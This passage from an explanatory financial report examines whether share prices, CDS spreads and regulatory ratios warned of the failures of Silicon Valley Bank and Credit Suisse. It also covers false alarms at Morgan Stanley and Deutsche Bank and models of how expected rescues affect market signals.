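Seay and Kimble (2025) studied 297 listed banks in *Pricing Tail Risks*, a Federal Reserve staff paper. They left out the banks that failed, their buyers and the eight American banks that regulators class as important to the global financial system. They measured returns against an index of regional bank shares and designed new measures of the danger, including these two.

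- **Market-adjusted capital** is the common equity tier 1 ratio after subtracting unrealised losses on all bonds and loans. They count a bank as weak if the result is below 7%.
- **Lower friction liquidity** is cash plus the available-for-sale bonds that a bank could sell without breaching its capital requirement, divided by uninsured deposits and short-term borrowing. A bank in the lowest quarter could cover less than 33% of the money that might leave. SVB could cover 22%.

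The table shows their estimates in percentage points. Those in brackets are not statistically significant.

| Type of bank | 3–8 March | 8–10 March | 10 March–31 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above-average uninsured deposits | −0.6 | (+0.5) | (+0.1) |
| Market-adjusted capital below 7% | −0.6 | (+0.7) | −5.5 |
| Extra effect of having both | (+0.4) | −1.2 | (+0.3) |
| Liquidity in the lowest quarter | (−0.2) | −1.2 | −4.7 |

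Seay and Kimble conclude that before the failure investors had priced in uninsured deposits and weak adjusted capital separately, but had overlooked the danger of the two together. The evidence that investors had priced in each risk separately is thin. Both estimates of −0.6 are significant only at the 10% level, and they cover just the last three trading days before SVB's announcement. A regression over so short a period can show what moved prices that week, but not whether investors had allowed for the losses months earlier.

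The two separate estimates of +0.5 and +0.7 cancel the extra effect of −1.2 during the run, so a bank with both weaknesses did no worse than a bank with neither, unless its liquidity was also low. The result for liquidity is clearer, with no visible effect before the failure and a large one afterwards.

Banks whose investors had the worst returns after SVB's failure were more likely to expand their reciprocal deposits in the next quarter. These arrangements split a large deposit among many banks so that insurance covers all of it.

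### Where the studies agree and differ

Both studies find that investors had marked down banks with many uninsured deposits before SVB failed, and that after the failure they favoured banks with cash to meet withdrawals. Choi and colleagues find no significant sign that prices in 2022 reflected the losses from higher interest rates, while Seay and Kimble find a small effect in early March 2023.

Both results can be right, because the studies measured different things. Choi and colleagues counted only losses on held-to-maturity bonds, which were close to zero at most banks. Seay and Kimble also included losses on loans and other bonds, but their measure mixes losses with capital, so a bank could fall below 7% because it had little capital to begin with. The studies also cover different periods, and the February result in the first fits the second quite well. Investors may have begun to pay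 attention to bond losses only a few weeks before the run, and the evidence supports at most a late and small adjustment.

### Missed, or judged unlikely to matter

One explanation for the weak response is that investors did not notice the losses. Steve Sosnick, a strategist at Interactive Brokers, told American Banker that he did not think investors had given much thought to what rising rates could do to bank balance sheets. The analysts' recommendations fit this view, and so does the bank's own publicity. The losses first exceeded the bank's equity in the third quarter of 2022, but its chief executive spoke of "strength and momentum" when the bank announced that quarter's results (SVB Financial Group (2022)).

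Choi and colleagues prefer another explanation. The figures were public, but the losses would hurt shareholders only if depositors forced the bank to sell assets, which investors thought unlikely. If a run would wipe out the shareholders and investors put its probability at 5%, they would pay only about 5% less for the shares. The price would then collapse when the run began, as SVB's did on 9 March, so a sudden fall does not prove that investors had been unaware of the losses.

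The second explanation fits the best-informed investors. Martin had done the calculation and still did not foresee a run within two months. This explanation also shows why investors could care about uninsured deposits without fearing a run, because uninsured depositors demand higher interest when rates rise, which reduces profits. The data cannot show which explanation fits other investors. The margin of error in Choi and colleagues' estimate for 2022 is about two percentage points either way, so a modest discount for bond losses could have gone undetected.

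Better disclosure could have helped if investors had overlooked the losses. But if they saw the losses and judged a run unlikely, more disclosure would not have moved the share price much, because they lacked information about what depositors would do. Under either explanation, the shares fell sharply too late to be a useful warning, since the regulator closed the bank on the second morning after the announcement.

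### What supervisors knew

Supervisors had access to all the information investors had, and more. From 2017 to 2021 they rated SVB satisfactory overall and gave its liquidity the highest mark. Rosengren and Comati point out that supervisors first downgraded the bank in August 2022, lowering its management and overall ratings to "less than satisfactory". The rating for sensitivity to market risk, which covers interest rates, stayed at "satisfactory" until the bank failed.

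Federal Reserve supervisors had already discussed unrealised losses and negative tangible equity across the banking system in September and October 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*. In December an internal memo noted that SVB would have a problem if withdrawals forced it to sell its bonds. By then clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year.

Rosengren and Comati argue that supervisors should have acted much earlier, because SVB had relied on uninsured deposits and long-dated bonds for well over a decade. Supervisors who acted on losses alone would have responded to at least one warning that later subsided, since SVB's held-to-maturity losses were already unusually large relative to its equity before the pandemic but shrank when interest rates fell.

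Among banks with assets of $10 billion to $250 billion at the end of 2022, Rosengren and Comati rank the ten with the largest share of uninsured deposits and the ten with the most held-to-maturity bonds relative to assets. SVB is the only bank on both lists. Signature and First Republic, which failed within two months of SVB, appear only on the uninsured-deposit list, along with seven banks that survived.

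## Credit Suisse, October 2022 to March 2023

Credit Suisse was one of Switzerland's two big international banks. Traders followed its credit default swaps (CDS) closely, so Credit Suisse is a better test of CDS spreads than Silicon Valley Bank. Its CDS curve inverted in October 2022, five and a half months before the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to UBS on 19 March 2023. But nine days before the sale, the curve had its normal upward slope again.

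### Two waves of withdrawals

Credit Suisse had been losing its clients' confidence for years. *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), by the Swiss regulator FINMA, describes repeated scandals from 2018 onwards and a loss of CHF 1.9 billion in the first half of 2022. In June 2022 the bank repaid one of its Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which are designed to absorb losses. It had to pay 9.75% interest on the replacement, much more than comparable banks paid. According to FINMA, market indicators, including CDS spreads, already showed Credit Suisse becoming an outlier among its competitors.

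On Saturday 1 October 2022, an Australian journalist tweeted that a large international bank was close to collapse. He did not name the bank, but many people assumed he meant Credit Suisse, and clients began to withdraw their money.

The swap prices in the table come from Bloomberg for 3 October, Creditflux's *Credit Suisse spreads hit year's new wides* for late November, and Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Default Swaps Are 18 Times UBS, 9 Times Deutsche Bank* for the one-year contract from 10 to 15 March. FINMA supplies the five-year spread for 15 March and the deposit and capital figures. The capital ratio is the common equity tier 1 ratio, and spreads are in basis points.

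| Date | One-year CDS | Five-year CDS | Shares | Deposits withdrawn (CHF billion) | Capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2022 | – | – | – | – | 12.6% |
| 3 October | over 500 | just over 300 | down 12%, then recovered | 92 in October | – |
| Late November | curve inverted | highest of the year | – | – | – |
| 31 December | – | – | – | 138 since 1 October | 14.1% |
| 10 March 2023 | below five-year | above one-year | – | – | little changed |
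| 13 March | – | – | – | 1.6 | – |
| 14 March | 836 | – | – | 2.7 | – |
| 15 March | up to 1,200 | above 1,000 | down 30% | 13.2 | – |
| 16 March | no agreed figure | – | – | 17.1 | – |
| 17 March | – | – | – | 10.1 | little changed |

Clients withdrew more than a third of the bank's CHF 370 billion of deposits in the last quarter of 2022. Some newspapers reported a lower figure, about CHF 110 billion, which is what the bank reported as the net outflow of all client assets, including investments.

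The second wave followed the failure of Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March. On 14 March Credit Suisse published its annual report, which questions from the American SEC had delayed, and admitted "material weaknesses" in its controls over financial reporting. The next day the chairman of Saudi National Bank, the largest shareholder, ruled out investing any more. According to IFR's *Credit Suisse at centre of renewed bank sell-off*, he did so for regulatory reasons, as more shares would have taken the Saudi stake above 10%.

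FINMA and the Swiss National Bank announced the same day that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements and could borrow from the central bank if necessary. Credit Suisse borrowed CHF 48 billion on 16 March, but that day's withdrawals were the largest of the week. FINMA writes that without another CHF 20 billion on 17 March, the bank would have been unable to pay its debts by midday.

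### What the October prices implied

Assuming the usual 40% recovery rate, a one-year spread of 500 basis points implies an 8% probability of default within a year, and a five-year spread of 300 basis points implies about 22% over five years. Both spreads can be right only if the hazard rate is about 8% in the first year and about 4% a year after that.

Many people in the market did not take these prices literally. Bloomberg reported that most traders blamed a general flight from risk and that few contracts changed hands that Monday, which exaggerated the moves. The fund manager Filippo Alloatti called the reaction overblown, partly because the state would help such a big bank. Benoit Soler, another fund manager, noticed that bondholders were gloomier than shareholders. The shares had halved since January but recovered that day's loss by the close.

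MSCI's analysis on 6 October put the chance of default within six months at about 2%, lower than Monday's prices suggested. A one-year spread of 500 basis points would have implied about 4% over the same period. The difference probably reflects timing, since spreads had begun to fall by Monday evening. MSCI described the bank's curve as flattened, whereas Bloomberg had called it inverted.

Credit Suisse failed 164 days later, within MSCI's six-month horizon. MSCI was still right on a strict reading, because the bank never defaulted on the debt that the swaps insured. One failure also cannot refute a probability of 2%. MSCI was mainly asking whether several European banks might fail together, as in 2008, and they did not.

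However, the analysis understated the risk that Credit Suisse would fail, because it did not allow for a state rescue. If investors expected the state to let creditors take losses in only one failure out of five, the same price implied a 10% chance of failure within six months. A reader could easily have mistaken the analysis's 2% for the chance that Credit Suisse would lose its independence.

MSCI's comparison between banks was more useful than its probabilities. Credit Suisse was the only major European bank whose curve had recently flattened; the others' had generally steepened. MSCI's five-year default probability for Deutsche Bank, the next most doubtful, was 17%, equivalent to a spread of about 225 basis points. A threshold of 300 basis points would therefore have flagged Credit Suisse but not Deutsche Bank.

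### A warning, and partly a cause

Bloomberg described the swap prices of 3 October as an all-time high, so the five-year spread must have first crossed 300 basis points on that day or very shortly before, giving a lead time of about 167 days. The October signal was a real warning because it also distinguished the bank from its peers.

It is harder to say whether the warning helped to bring the bank down. The rise in the CDS spread could have caused withdrawals, or the rumour could have caused both. For October, the official accounts point to the rumour. FINMA writes that speculation on social media set off withdrawals by clients who were already nervous. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) also puts the tweet first, followed by the fall in the share price and then the withdrawals. Neither account attributes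 the October run to CDS spreads.

The spread probably still played a part. Bloomberg reported that executives spent the weekend after the tweet talking to clients and investors worried about the falling share price and the widening CDS spread. FINMA says rating downgrades in 2022 widened the spread and made funding more expensive, and that some money market funds then reduced the amounts they would lend.

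The withdrawals fit a run by people who watch markets, but do not prove that market prices caused it. In the last quarter of 2022, clients withdrew 81% of the investment bank's deposits. Outflows were 81% in the Americas, 51% in Asia-Pacific and 24% in Switzerland. Large international clients are more likely than Swiss savers to follow CDS spreads, but they can also move their money more easily and have more of it above any insurance limit.

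FINMA attributes some of the March withdrawals directly to market prices. It writes that falling share and AT1 bond prices and a rising CDS spread on 15 March reinforced the crisis of confidence. Deposit outflows then accelerated sharply, and trading partners demanded more collateral. By then, a client who looked at the spread had good reason to leave, whatever the bank's accounts showed.

The October withdrawals mattered more to the outcome than the October spread did. Before the withdrawals, Credit Suisse held about CHF 227 billion of liquid assets, far more than the rules required, because FINMA had demanded a larger reserve after the market turmoil of 2020. According to the New Bagehot Project, FINMA's chair, Marlene Amstad, said that the bank got through October only because of this extra reserve. Credit Suisse never rebuilt it, so the bank entered March with much less in liquid assets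 to meet withdrawals.

In its press release on the inquiry, the Swiss Parliament (2024) holds the board and top executives responsible because they had defied many interventions by FINMA. The events of October were therefore a warning of an existing weakness, which neither the tweet nor the spread had caused. The run that accompanied them made the failure more likely, but the spread contributed to that run only to a limited extent.

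#### How the authorities used the time

The Swiss authorities knew Credit Suisse was in trouble without relying on the CDS market. The Swiss National Bank had monitored Credit Suisse's liquidity daily since June 2022, and FINMA had received daily figures since the end of July. On 5 October the joint crisis committee of the regulator, the central bank and the finance ministry moved to its highest alert.

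The authorities spent the next five months planning a rescue. In October the central bank's chairman sounded out the chairman of UBS about a takeover. In November Swiss, American and British authorities rehearsed a restructuring of Credit Suisse using live data. In January Credit Suisse gave FINMA a list of four possible buyers. By 18 March clients' confidence had not recovered, and FINMA had an order ready to restructure the bank if the talks with UBS failed.

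### The curve returns to normal

Market concern increased again in late November, after shareholders had approved CHF 4 billion of new capital. The five-year spread reached its highest level of the year and the short end of the curve became more inverted. Conditions then improved. Credit Suisse sold almost CHF 4 billion of long-term bonds in early January, and clients did not react significantly when it announced a CHF 7.3 billion loss for 2022 on 9 February. By Friday 10 March, one-year protection was again cheaper than five-year protection.

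Nine days before the failure, the Credit Suisse curve was no longer inverted, so anyone who used inversion as the threshold would have seen no warning. The curve inverted again the following week, only four or five days before the failure. Lehman's spread had also been falsely reassuring in May 2008.

Investors were partly right, because the bank's liquidity did improve slightly in January and February, but they did not know how close it had come to failing. The parliamentary inquiry found that Credit Suisse considered asking for emergency loans three times between October and December but held back, partly because it feared how the news would look. On 28 December, Amstad told the central bank's chairman that the bank was in extremely dire condition.

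In December the central bank's chairman and the finance minister publicly supported Credit Suisse's new strategy, although the authorities had privately doubted since late November that it would work and were discussing a sale with the bank. Credit Suisse's chairman said that month that outflows had stopped. According to finews.asia's *How Credit Suisse Became a Dead Bank Walking*, FINMA's director later said they had only decreased gradually in November and December. FINMA examined the Credit Suisse chairman's statements and found insufficient grounds for proceedings.

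The inquiry could not determine whether the official support calmed the markets. If it did, it also made the CDS spread less accurate, because a spread can only reflect what traders know or suspect, and the people with the best information were trying to prevent alarm.

### Unreliable quotes in the last days

Published prices for one-year protection differed widely in the bank's last week. The data service CMAQ recorded 835.9 basis points on Tuesday 14 March. Two people told Bloomberg that traders saw prices of up to 1,200 on Wednesday morning, while a Rabobank analyst quoted by IFR that day said "over 800". Bloomberg Law's *Lessons of Lehman Era Led Credit Suisse CDS Pricing to Surge* (2023) reports that protection on Thursday cost more than twice as much as it had for Lehman or Bear Stearns in their last full trading session.

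The differences arose partly because prices were rising from day to day. Data services also lag behind dealers in a fast market, as Bloomberg noted, and dealers were no longer quoting prices in a way that converts neatly into a yearly spread.

#### Upfront payments

When default seems close, a seller of protection does not want to wait for premiums that may stop within weeks. Dealers therefore ask for a lump sum at the start, quoted in "points" (percentages of the amount insured), plus a small fixed yearly premium.

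Suppose the fixed premium is 1% a year, the recovery rate is 40% and the contract lasts one year. If p is the probability of default within that year, the two sides break even when

upfront payment + premiums expected = p × (1 − 0.40).

With 10 points upfront and expected premiums of about 0.9 points, p is 10.9/60, or 18%. That is equivalent to a yearly spread of about 1,200 basis points. The table applies the same calculation to other prices.

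| Points upfront | Equivalent one-year spread (basis points) | Default within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 630 | 10% |
| 10 | 1,200 | 18% |
| 15 | 1,850 | 26% |
| 20 | 2,600 | 35% |

Ramnarayan and Ronalds-Hannon (2023), in *The Credit Suisse turmoil triggered a throwback to 2008*, report that on Wednesday dealers' buying and selling prices for protection were as much as 10 points apart. If a dealer would buy at 10 points and sell at 20, a newspaper could accurately report 1,200, 1,850 or 2,600 basis points, depending on whether its source gave the buying price, the midpoint or the selling price. There may have been no trades at any of these prices.

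#### Who was buying

Many of the buyers were other banks protecting themselves. A bank whose derivatives with Credit Suisse are in profit loses money if Credit Suisse cannot pay. It must record a charge for that risk, and the charge grows as the spread widens, even if Credit Suisse meets every payment. Banks have special desks that buy CDS protection to offset the charge. These desks mostly wanted short-dated contracts, which pushed up the one-year price in particular.

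The market for credit default swaps on Credit Suisse was small enough that a few urgent orders could move the price a long way. On 10 March, the swaps covered a net $2.06 billion of debt, while the bank had €41.8 billion of bonds falling due by the end of 2024. Part of the one-year spread reflected other banks' hedging needs and had little to do with new information about Credit Suisse.

#### Which figures to trust

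Tuesday's 836 basis points is the best of the one-year figures, because an established data service recorded it before the worst of the panic. It implies a 13% chance of default within a year. Wednesday's figure can be checked against the bond market, where the spread on one of the bank's senior bonds, due in August 2026, rose during the day from 378 to 771 basis points, which implies about a 12% chance of default within a year. Neither the 1,200 basis points reported on Wednesday morning nor Thursday's comparison with Lehman gives a reliable probability of default.

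All the sources agree that the danger was specific to Credit Suisse. Bloomberg put Credit Suisse's one-year spread on Tuesday at about 18 times that of UBS and nine times that of Deutsche Bank, which implies spreads of only about 46 and 93 basis points for those two banks. The conclusion would hold even if the quote were wrong by half.

AT1 bonds were a better guide than swaps to whether the bank would survive, because their holders could lose everything in a state rescue. The 9.75% bond issued in June 2022 traded at 86.50 before Silicon Valley Bank's troubles, opened at 72.30 on Wednesday and fell to 30.20 by late afternoon. The authorities wrote it down to zero four days later. If the bond would have been worth 86.50 had the bank survived and nothing otherwise, the probability of a write-down rose from 16% to 65% during Wednesday. This estimate is rough because frightened investors also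 demand a discount for bearing risk.

### Why the bank met its capital requirements to the end

Credit Suisse ended 2022 with a common equity tier 1 ratio of 14.1%, above the average for European banks. FINMA says the ratio had barely changed by mid-March 2023.

Withdrawals reduce a bank's capital only if they force it to sell assets at a loss or pay more for funding. For example, a bank might have 30 in cash and 70 in loans, funded by 92 in deposits and 8 in shareholders' capital. If depositors withdraw 20, cash falls to 10 and deposits to 72, but capital stays at 8. The bank's ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets also stays the same, because cash carries no risk weight. Credit Suisse's losses in early 2023 did reduce its capital, but its business was also shrinking and so needed less capital.

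The liquidity coverage ratio, the main liquidity rule, did not reveal the danger in time either. It divides a bank's liquid assets by the net outflow that regulators assume for 30 days of stress, and the legal minimum is 100%. In October 2022 clients withdrew CHF 92 billion, almost exactly the CHF 91 billion that regulators had assumed, but the withdrawals continued after the 30 days. The ratio fell from 192% in the third quarter to 144% at the end of the year, and averaged about 150% in early 2023.

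The liquidity ratio of 150% did not help much in March because it covered the whole group, while payments and securities trades went through the parent bank, Credit Suisse AG. The parent needed cash in the right currencies on the day each payment was due. Trading partners cut their limits, and some insisted on payment before delivery. FINMA concludes that the parent's foreign currency holdings, not the liquidity ratio, determined whether the bank could keep paying.

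#### The parent bank's capital

The parent's capital was weaker than its published figures suggested. Much of it consisted of stakes in foreign subsidiaries, and a change in Swiss accounting rules required the bank to value each of these separately. Under that method, the bank must write down subsidiaries that have lost value and keep those that have gained at their original cost. In 2017 FINMA granted an exemption, which it called a regulatory filter, that let the parent continue to value the subsidiaries as a group when calculating its capital ratio. The exemption took effect at the end of 2019.

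If two subsidiaries cost 50 each and are now worth 30 and 70, valuing them separately gives 30 + 50 = 80. Valuing them together gives 100, so the bank reports 20 more in capital.

The Parliamentary Investigation Committee found that the filter added CHF 15.3 billion when the bank first applied it, almost twice what FINMA had expected. Without it, the parent's capital ratio would have fallen to 5% in the third quarter of 2022, well below the minimum. The lowest ratio the bank reported was 9.7%. The committee concludes that the filter allowed the parent to appear sufficiently capitalised until the end, and that outsiders could hardly understand the bank's disclosure of it. FINMA replies that the bank published the effect every quarter, so investors knew about it. Both claims can be correct, because investors could have seen the published figure without understanding it.

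Because of the filter, the statement that the bank "met its capital requirements" was weaker evidence of financial strength for the parent than for the group. The filter did not change the value of the subsidiaries or the group's ratio of 14.1%.

#### Insolvency or loss of confidence

FINMA considers that Credit Suisse was still solvent on 17 March if valued as a continuing business. It uses "imminent insolvency" to mean that the bank was about to run out of money. That would have forced the bank to value its assets at what they would sell for, which FINMA expected to reduce the bank's capital massively.

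There is some evidence that Credit Suisse's assets were sound. UBS demanded a state guarantee on a portfolio of hard-to-value assets, under which UBS would bear the first CHF 5 billion of losses and the state up to CHF 9 billion more. After examining the portfolio, UBS gave up the guarantee in August 2023 without using it. But UBS had also bought the bank cheaply and benefited from the AT1 write-down, so it could take more risk.

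The opposing evidence concerns the business more than the existing assets. When Credit Suisse tried to sell parts of its investment bank in 2022, the prices fell far short of its own valuations. It also expected several more quarters of losses. A bank in this position can have positive capital and still be worth little to a buyer.

Credit Suisse's failure is better described as a loss of confidence than as a hidden insolvency, which the official reports do not establish. But clients had reasons to leave that a capital ratio does not measure. Swissinfo's *Swiss National Bank wants more resilience after Credit Suisse crash* describes a report in which the central bank took a similar view, that meeting the capital rules is necessary but not sufficient for confidence.

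### Who lost money

The rescue treated the bank's investors very differently.

| Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Shares | Kept some value; UBS's first offer was CHF 1 billion for the whole bank |
| AT1 bonds | Written down to zero, a loss of CHF 16.5 billion |
| Tier 2 and senior bonds | Not written down; UBS took over the debts |
| Deposits | Protected |
| CDS protection | No payout |

UBS first offered CHF 1 billion for Credit Suisse, four months after shareholders had put in CHF 4 billion of new capital. Credit Suisse refused, and the authorities increased their guarantees to help obtain a better price. The share price had correctly signalled heavy losses for shareholders, even though it recovered from its fall on 3 October within the day.

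Senior bondholders who sold in panic on 15 March took a loss, while those who kept their bonds lost nothing because UBS took over the debt soon afterwards.

Buyers of CDS protection had identified the right bank but generally could not collect, because the industry committee unanimously decided that the AT1 write-down was not a credit event. They were left with contracts on a bank that was now safe, and the cost of protection fell sharply after the rescue. Someone who paid 10 points upfront on 15 March to insure $10 million of debt spent $1 million on a contract that soon lost most of its value.

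#### The AT1 write-down and the appeals

Credit Suisse's shareholders kept some value while AT1 holders got nothing, although shareholders normally lose everything before any bondholder does. FINMA defends this on the grounds that the bonds' terms allowed a write-down if the bank needed extraordinary state support. It argues that AT1 bonds are meant to absorb losses before a formal restructuring begins, and can therefore absorb them before the shares do.

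FINMA based the write-down on its existing powers and on an emergency ordinance that the Swiss government amended on 19 March, the day of the sale. The parliamentary inquiry records that UBS had listed the write-down among its conditions on 16 March.

About 2,500 bondholders challenged FINMA's order, and their 230 appeals were pending before the Federal Administrative Court when FINMA published its report in December 2023. The swaps committee based its decision on the low rank of the AT1 bonds, so the decision does not depend on whether the write-down was lawful.

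## False alarms, and what happens when people act on the signal

On 29 September 2008, two weeks after Lehman's bankruptcy, Congress rejected the first version of the government's bank rescue plan. That day, one-year protection against default by Morgan Stanley, another large investment bank, cost 1,748 basis points. *A New Capital Regulation For Large Financial Institutions* (Hart and Zingales, 2009) lists one-year spreads for the main American institutions. The table converts some of them into default probabilities, assuming the usual 40% recovery rate.

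| Bank | Date | One-year spread (basis points) | Default within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear Stearns | 14 March 2008 | 1,264 | 19% |
| Lehman Brothers | Last price before its bankruptcy | 1,128 | 17% |
| Morgan Stanley | 29 September 2008 | 1,748 | 25% |
| Goldman Sachs | 29 September 2008 | 715 | 11% |
| JPMorgan Chase | 29 September 2008 | 103 | 2% |

Morgan Stanley's spread was higher than those of Bear Stearns and Lehman just before they failed. It was also 17 times JPMorgan's, so comparing it with other banks' spreads would have confirmed the alarm.

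Morgan Stanley survived, but with a lot of help. On 21 September the Federal Reserve let it become a bank holding company, which gave it lasting access to central bank loans. In October the Japanese bank Mitsubishi UFJ invested $9 billion and the US Treasury $10 billion, and the fear that Morgan Stanley would fail next subsided.

Investors still had doubts about it years later. In June 2012, according to Treasury & Risk, its bonds traded at prices that implied a junk credit rating, two levels below the worst rating Moody's was then considering for it. The average CDS spread of the six biggest American banks was 257 basis points, down from 453 in October 2008 and 360 in November 2011. A threshold of 300 would have flagged the average big bank twice in just over three years, but none of the six has failed. One fund manager thought traders were using bank CDS to bet on the economy as a whole.

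### Deutsche Bank, 2016 and 2023

Deutsche Bank, Germany's largest lender, faced a scare in September 2016, when the US Department of Justice asked it for $14 billion to settle claims over mortgage securities. The bank settled for $7.2 billion in December, and the scare ended without state aid.

The second scare came on Friday 24 March 2023, five days after the sale of Credit Suisse. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that Deutsche Bank's shares fell by as much as 15%, the most since March 2020, and that analysts struggled to explain why. Kitco's *What are credit default swaps and why are they causing trouble* (2023) puts the bank's CDS spread that week at its highest in more than four years. MSCI's estimate for October 2022 was a 17% chance of default within five years, so the March peak probably implied about that much or more.

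Chancellor Olaf Scholz publicly spoke in support of the bank on the Friday, which was the only official support it received. On the Monday, the bank published a presentation on how varied its depositors were, and its shares recovered some of their losses that day. By Tuesday the CDS spread had also fallen, though it was still far above its level before the turmoil, according to Kitco's *ECB's Enria says market nervousness is a concern* (2023).

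#### Whether one small trade caused it

Bloomberg reported that regulators suspected the Friday sell-off was triggered by a single bet of roughly €5 million on swaps tied to Deutsche Bank's junior debt. That day the bank lost about €1.6 billion of market value, and an index of European bank shares lost more than €30 billion. Bloomberg's sources did not know who had placed the bet and had seen no evidence of wrongdoing. One said some data pointed to hedging. Andrea Enria, the European Central Bank's head of bank supervision, did not name a bank but warned that "with a few millions, you can move the CDS spreads".

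The trade may have been much larger than €5 million. American rules conceal the exact size of any trade of $5 million or more, as ISDA, the swap dealers' trade body, points out in *Understanding risk management and liquidity in Single Name CDS* (2023). In *Deutsche Bank Credit Default Swaps*, Clarus, a data firm, found eight trades that could have been well above the reporting limit. Clarus thought a trade close to the limit was unlikely to have caused a sell-off, because volumes had been similar or higher on earlier days, especially 16 March.

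In 2025 IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, found no evidence that swap prices had caused the fall in bank shares in March 2023. It concluded that swap trading was a reaction to the stress, according to FindKnowDo's *IOSCO Evaluates Transparency and Liquidity in the Single-Name CDS Market*. This makes it less likely that a single swap trade set off the fall, but doesn't rule it out, because swap spreads jumped and shares fell at about the same time and there were few swap trades to study.

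The market was thin enough for a modest order to move the price. Bloomberg counted at least $51 million of trades in Deutsche Bank's most popular contract over two days. In a typical quarter of 2022, only 7 to 16 companies and banks worldwide had swaps that traded more than ten times a day, according to ISDA. The number rose to 55 in the first quarter of 2023.

### Kaupthing and Glitnir

Spreads on the Icelandic banks Kaupthing and Glitnir peaked in July 2008 at 35% above the level Bear Stearns had reached before its sale. If Bear's 740 basis points is the right comparison, the peak was about 1,000 basis points, which implies a 57% chance of default within five years. In August, after the banks' results had calmed the market, an observer could reasonably have called the July peak a false alarm.

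Both banks failed in October, about three months after the peak. The July alarm was false if the test counts only failures within two months, but correct if it counts failures within six. The calm after the results was more misleading than the alarm, as it was for Lehman in May 2008 and for Credit Suisse in early March 2023.

### Scoring a rescued bank

Whether the signal for Morgan Stanley was a false alarm depends on what it was supposed to predict. The bank paid its debts, so the alarm was false for anyone who sold protection against its default. It may have been correct for a supervisor who wanted to know whether the bank could survive without help, but we cannot observe what would have happened without support from the Federal Reserve, Mitsubishi UFJ and the Treasury.

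No simple rule for scoring rescued banks avoids this problem. Avino and colleagues count a bank as failed if the state put capital into it, so a warning about Morgan Stanley would count as correct. But the Treasury also invested in JPMorgan that October, so the same rule would count JPMorgan, whose spread was 103 basis points, as a missed failure. Leaving out all rescued banks would remove many of the cases in which the signal was strongest. Counting them all as survivors would turn warnings into false alarms whenever a government responded to the danger.

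An alarm can also look false because the bank acted on it. If a bank cuts its risks in time, the record will show a high spread and no failure. By August 2008 Morgan Stanley was reportedly watching its own CDS spread and planned to lend less if the spread rose too high.

If one bank survives, that doesn't prove it was wrong to put its chance of default at 25%. Only a large sample can show how often banks with high spreads go on to fail.

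### How an alarm can bring on the failure

A high spread can weaken a bank. Suppose a bank has assets of 104 and debts of 100, and must renew 40 of those debts this year. If lenders trust the bank, it renews them at the usual rate and stays solvent. But if a jump in the CDS spread leads lenders to demand ten percentage points more, the bank pays an extra 4 in interest, which uses up its whole cushion. Lenders can therefore be right whether they expect trouble or not, even though the bank's assets are the same in both cases.

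Frightened lenders often refuse to renew loans at any price, as Bear Stearns's did. ESRB's *Credit default swaps* (2025), a task-force report for the European Union's financial-stability board, describes other ways that rising CDS spreads can strain banks. Lenders and bond dealers use the CDS spread as a benchmark, so a higher spread can raise a bank's borrowing costs directly. Some financial rules also use CDS spreads to measure risk, so a general rise in spreads can increase many institutions' capital requirements at once, in the middle of a crisis.

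It is hard to measure how often a rising spread harms a bank, because spreads also rise when a bank is already failing. Bear Stearns's clients left partly because of its spread, but they were also right to doubt its mortgage assets. The October 2022 spike in Credit Suisse's spread probably did the bank only limited harm, and the alarm over Deutsche Bank faded within days. A rising spread seems most dangerous when lenders can withdraw their money quickly and already have other reasons to worry.

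### How an expected rescue hides the weakness

If investors expect the authorities to help a weak bank, its share price may stay too high to reveal the weakness. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) analyses this problem with a model in which investors know a firm's true condition and a supervisor tries to infer it from the share price.

In a small example based on their model, investors know what a bank's shares would be worth without intervention. The supervisor can raise that value by 20, for instance by replacing bad managers. Intervening is costly for the supervisor, so it is worthwhile only if the shares would otherwise be worth less than 50. If investors expect the supervisor to make the right choice every time, they will pay the following prices.

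| Value without help | Supervisor's best choice | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Help | 50 |
| 40 | Help | 60 |
| 45 | Help | 65 |
| 60 | Do nothing | 60 |
| 65 | Do nothing | 65 |
| 80 | Do nothing | 80 |

A price of 60 could belong to a weak bank worth 40 or a sound bank worth 60. Every price from 50 up to 70 is ambiguous in the same way.

A supervisor who sees only the price has no good way to respond to a price of 60. If the supervisor helps any bank trading at 60, investors will expect the sound bank to get help too and bid its shares up to 80. If the supervisor does nothing, the weak bank's shares will fall to 40. Either way, the two prices would then differ, so the supervisor could tell the banks apart and would go back to helping only the weak one, which would return both prices to 60. In the model no set of prices is stable in this situation, and Bond and colleagues suggest that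 dealers in a real market might stop quoting prices.

#### What helps the supervisor

The supervisor can solve the problem with a reasonably accurate estimate from bank inspections. Two banks with the same price differ by 20 in underlying value, so an estimate whose error is always less than 10 will tell them apart. If the price is 60 and the inspectors' estimate is 47, the true value lies between 37 and 57, so the bank must be the weak one. If the error could be as large as 15, an estimate of 50 would fit both banks. Market prices are therefore most useful to supervisors who already know a lot about the bank, and they cannot replace inspections.

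Mistakes can become self-sustaining when supervisors' estimates are only just accurate enough. Supervisors who watch share prices may then intervene too often, because investors expect them to, and those who watch debt prices may intervene too little.

Bond and colleagues also suggest that supervisors could watch share and debt prices together, publish what they know, or set up a market in a contract that pays out if the supervisor intervenes. In the example, that contract would have a high price for the bank worth 40 and a price near zero for the bank worth 60, although their shares cost the same.

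The ambiguity disappears if intervention hurts the security's holders. If intervention took 20 from shareholders instead of adding 20, shares in every bank worth less than 50 would trade below 30, and shares in every other bank would trade at 50 or more. So a rescue that protects creditors at the shareholders' expense makes the share price more informative and the CDS spread less informative.

The model assumes that prices reflect what traders know, but an expected rescue can also discourage them from trading on that knowledge. An investor who bets against a weak bank loses the profit if the state rescues the bank. Boleslavsky, Kelly and Taylor (2017) show that informed investors then avoid large trades in the cases where the authorities most need the information. Bond and Goldstein (2015), in *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices*, conclude that a government may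 sometimes do better by promising to rely less on market prices.

### Hart and Zingales's trigger

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales propose using a large bank's CDS spread to trigger a kind of margin call. An investor who buys shares with a broker's loan must put in more money if the shares fall, or the broker sells them. The bank's shareholders would face a similar choice when its CDS spread rose.

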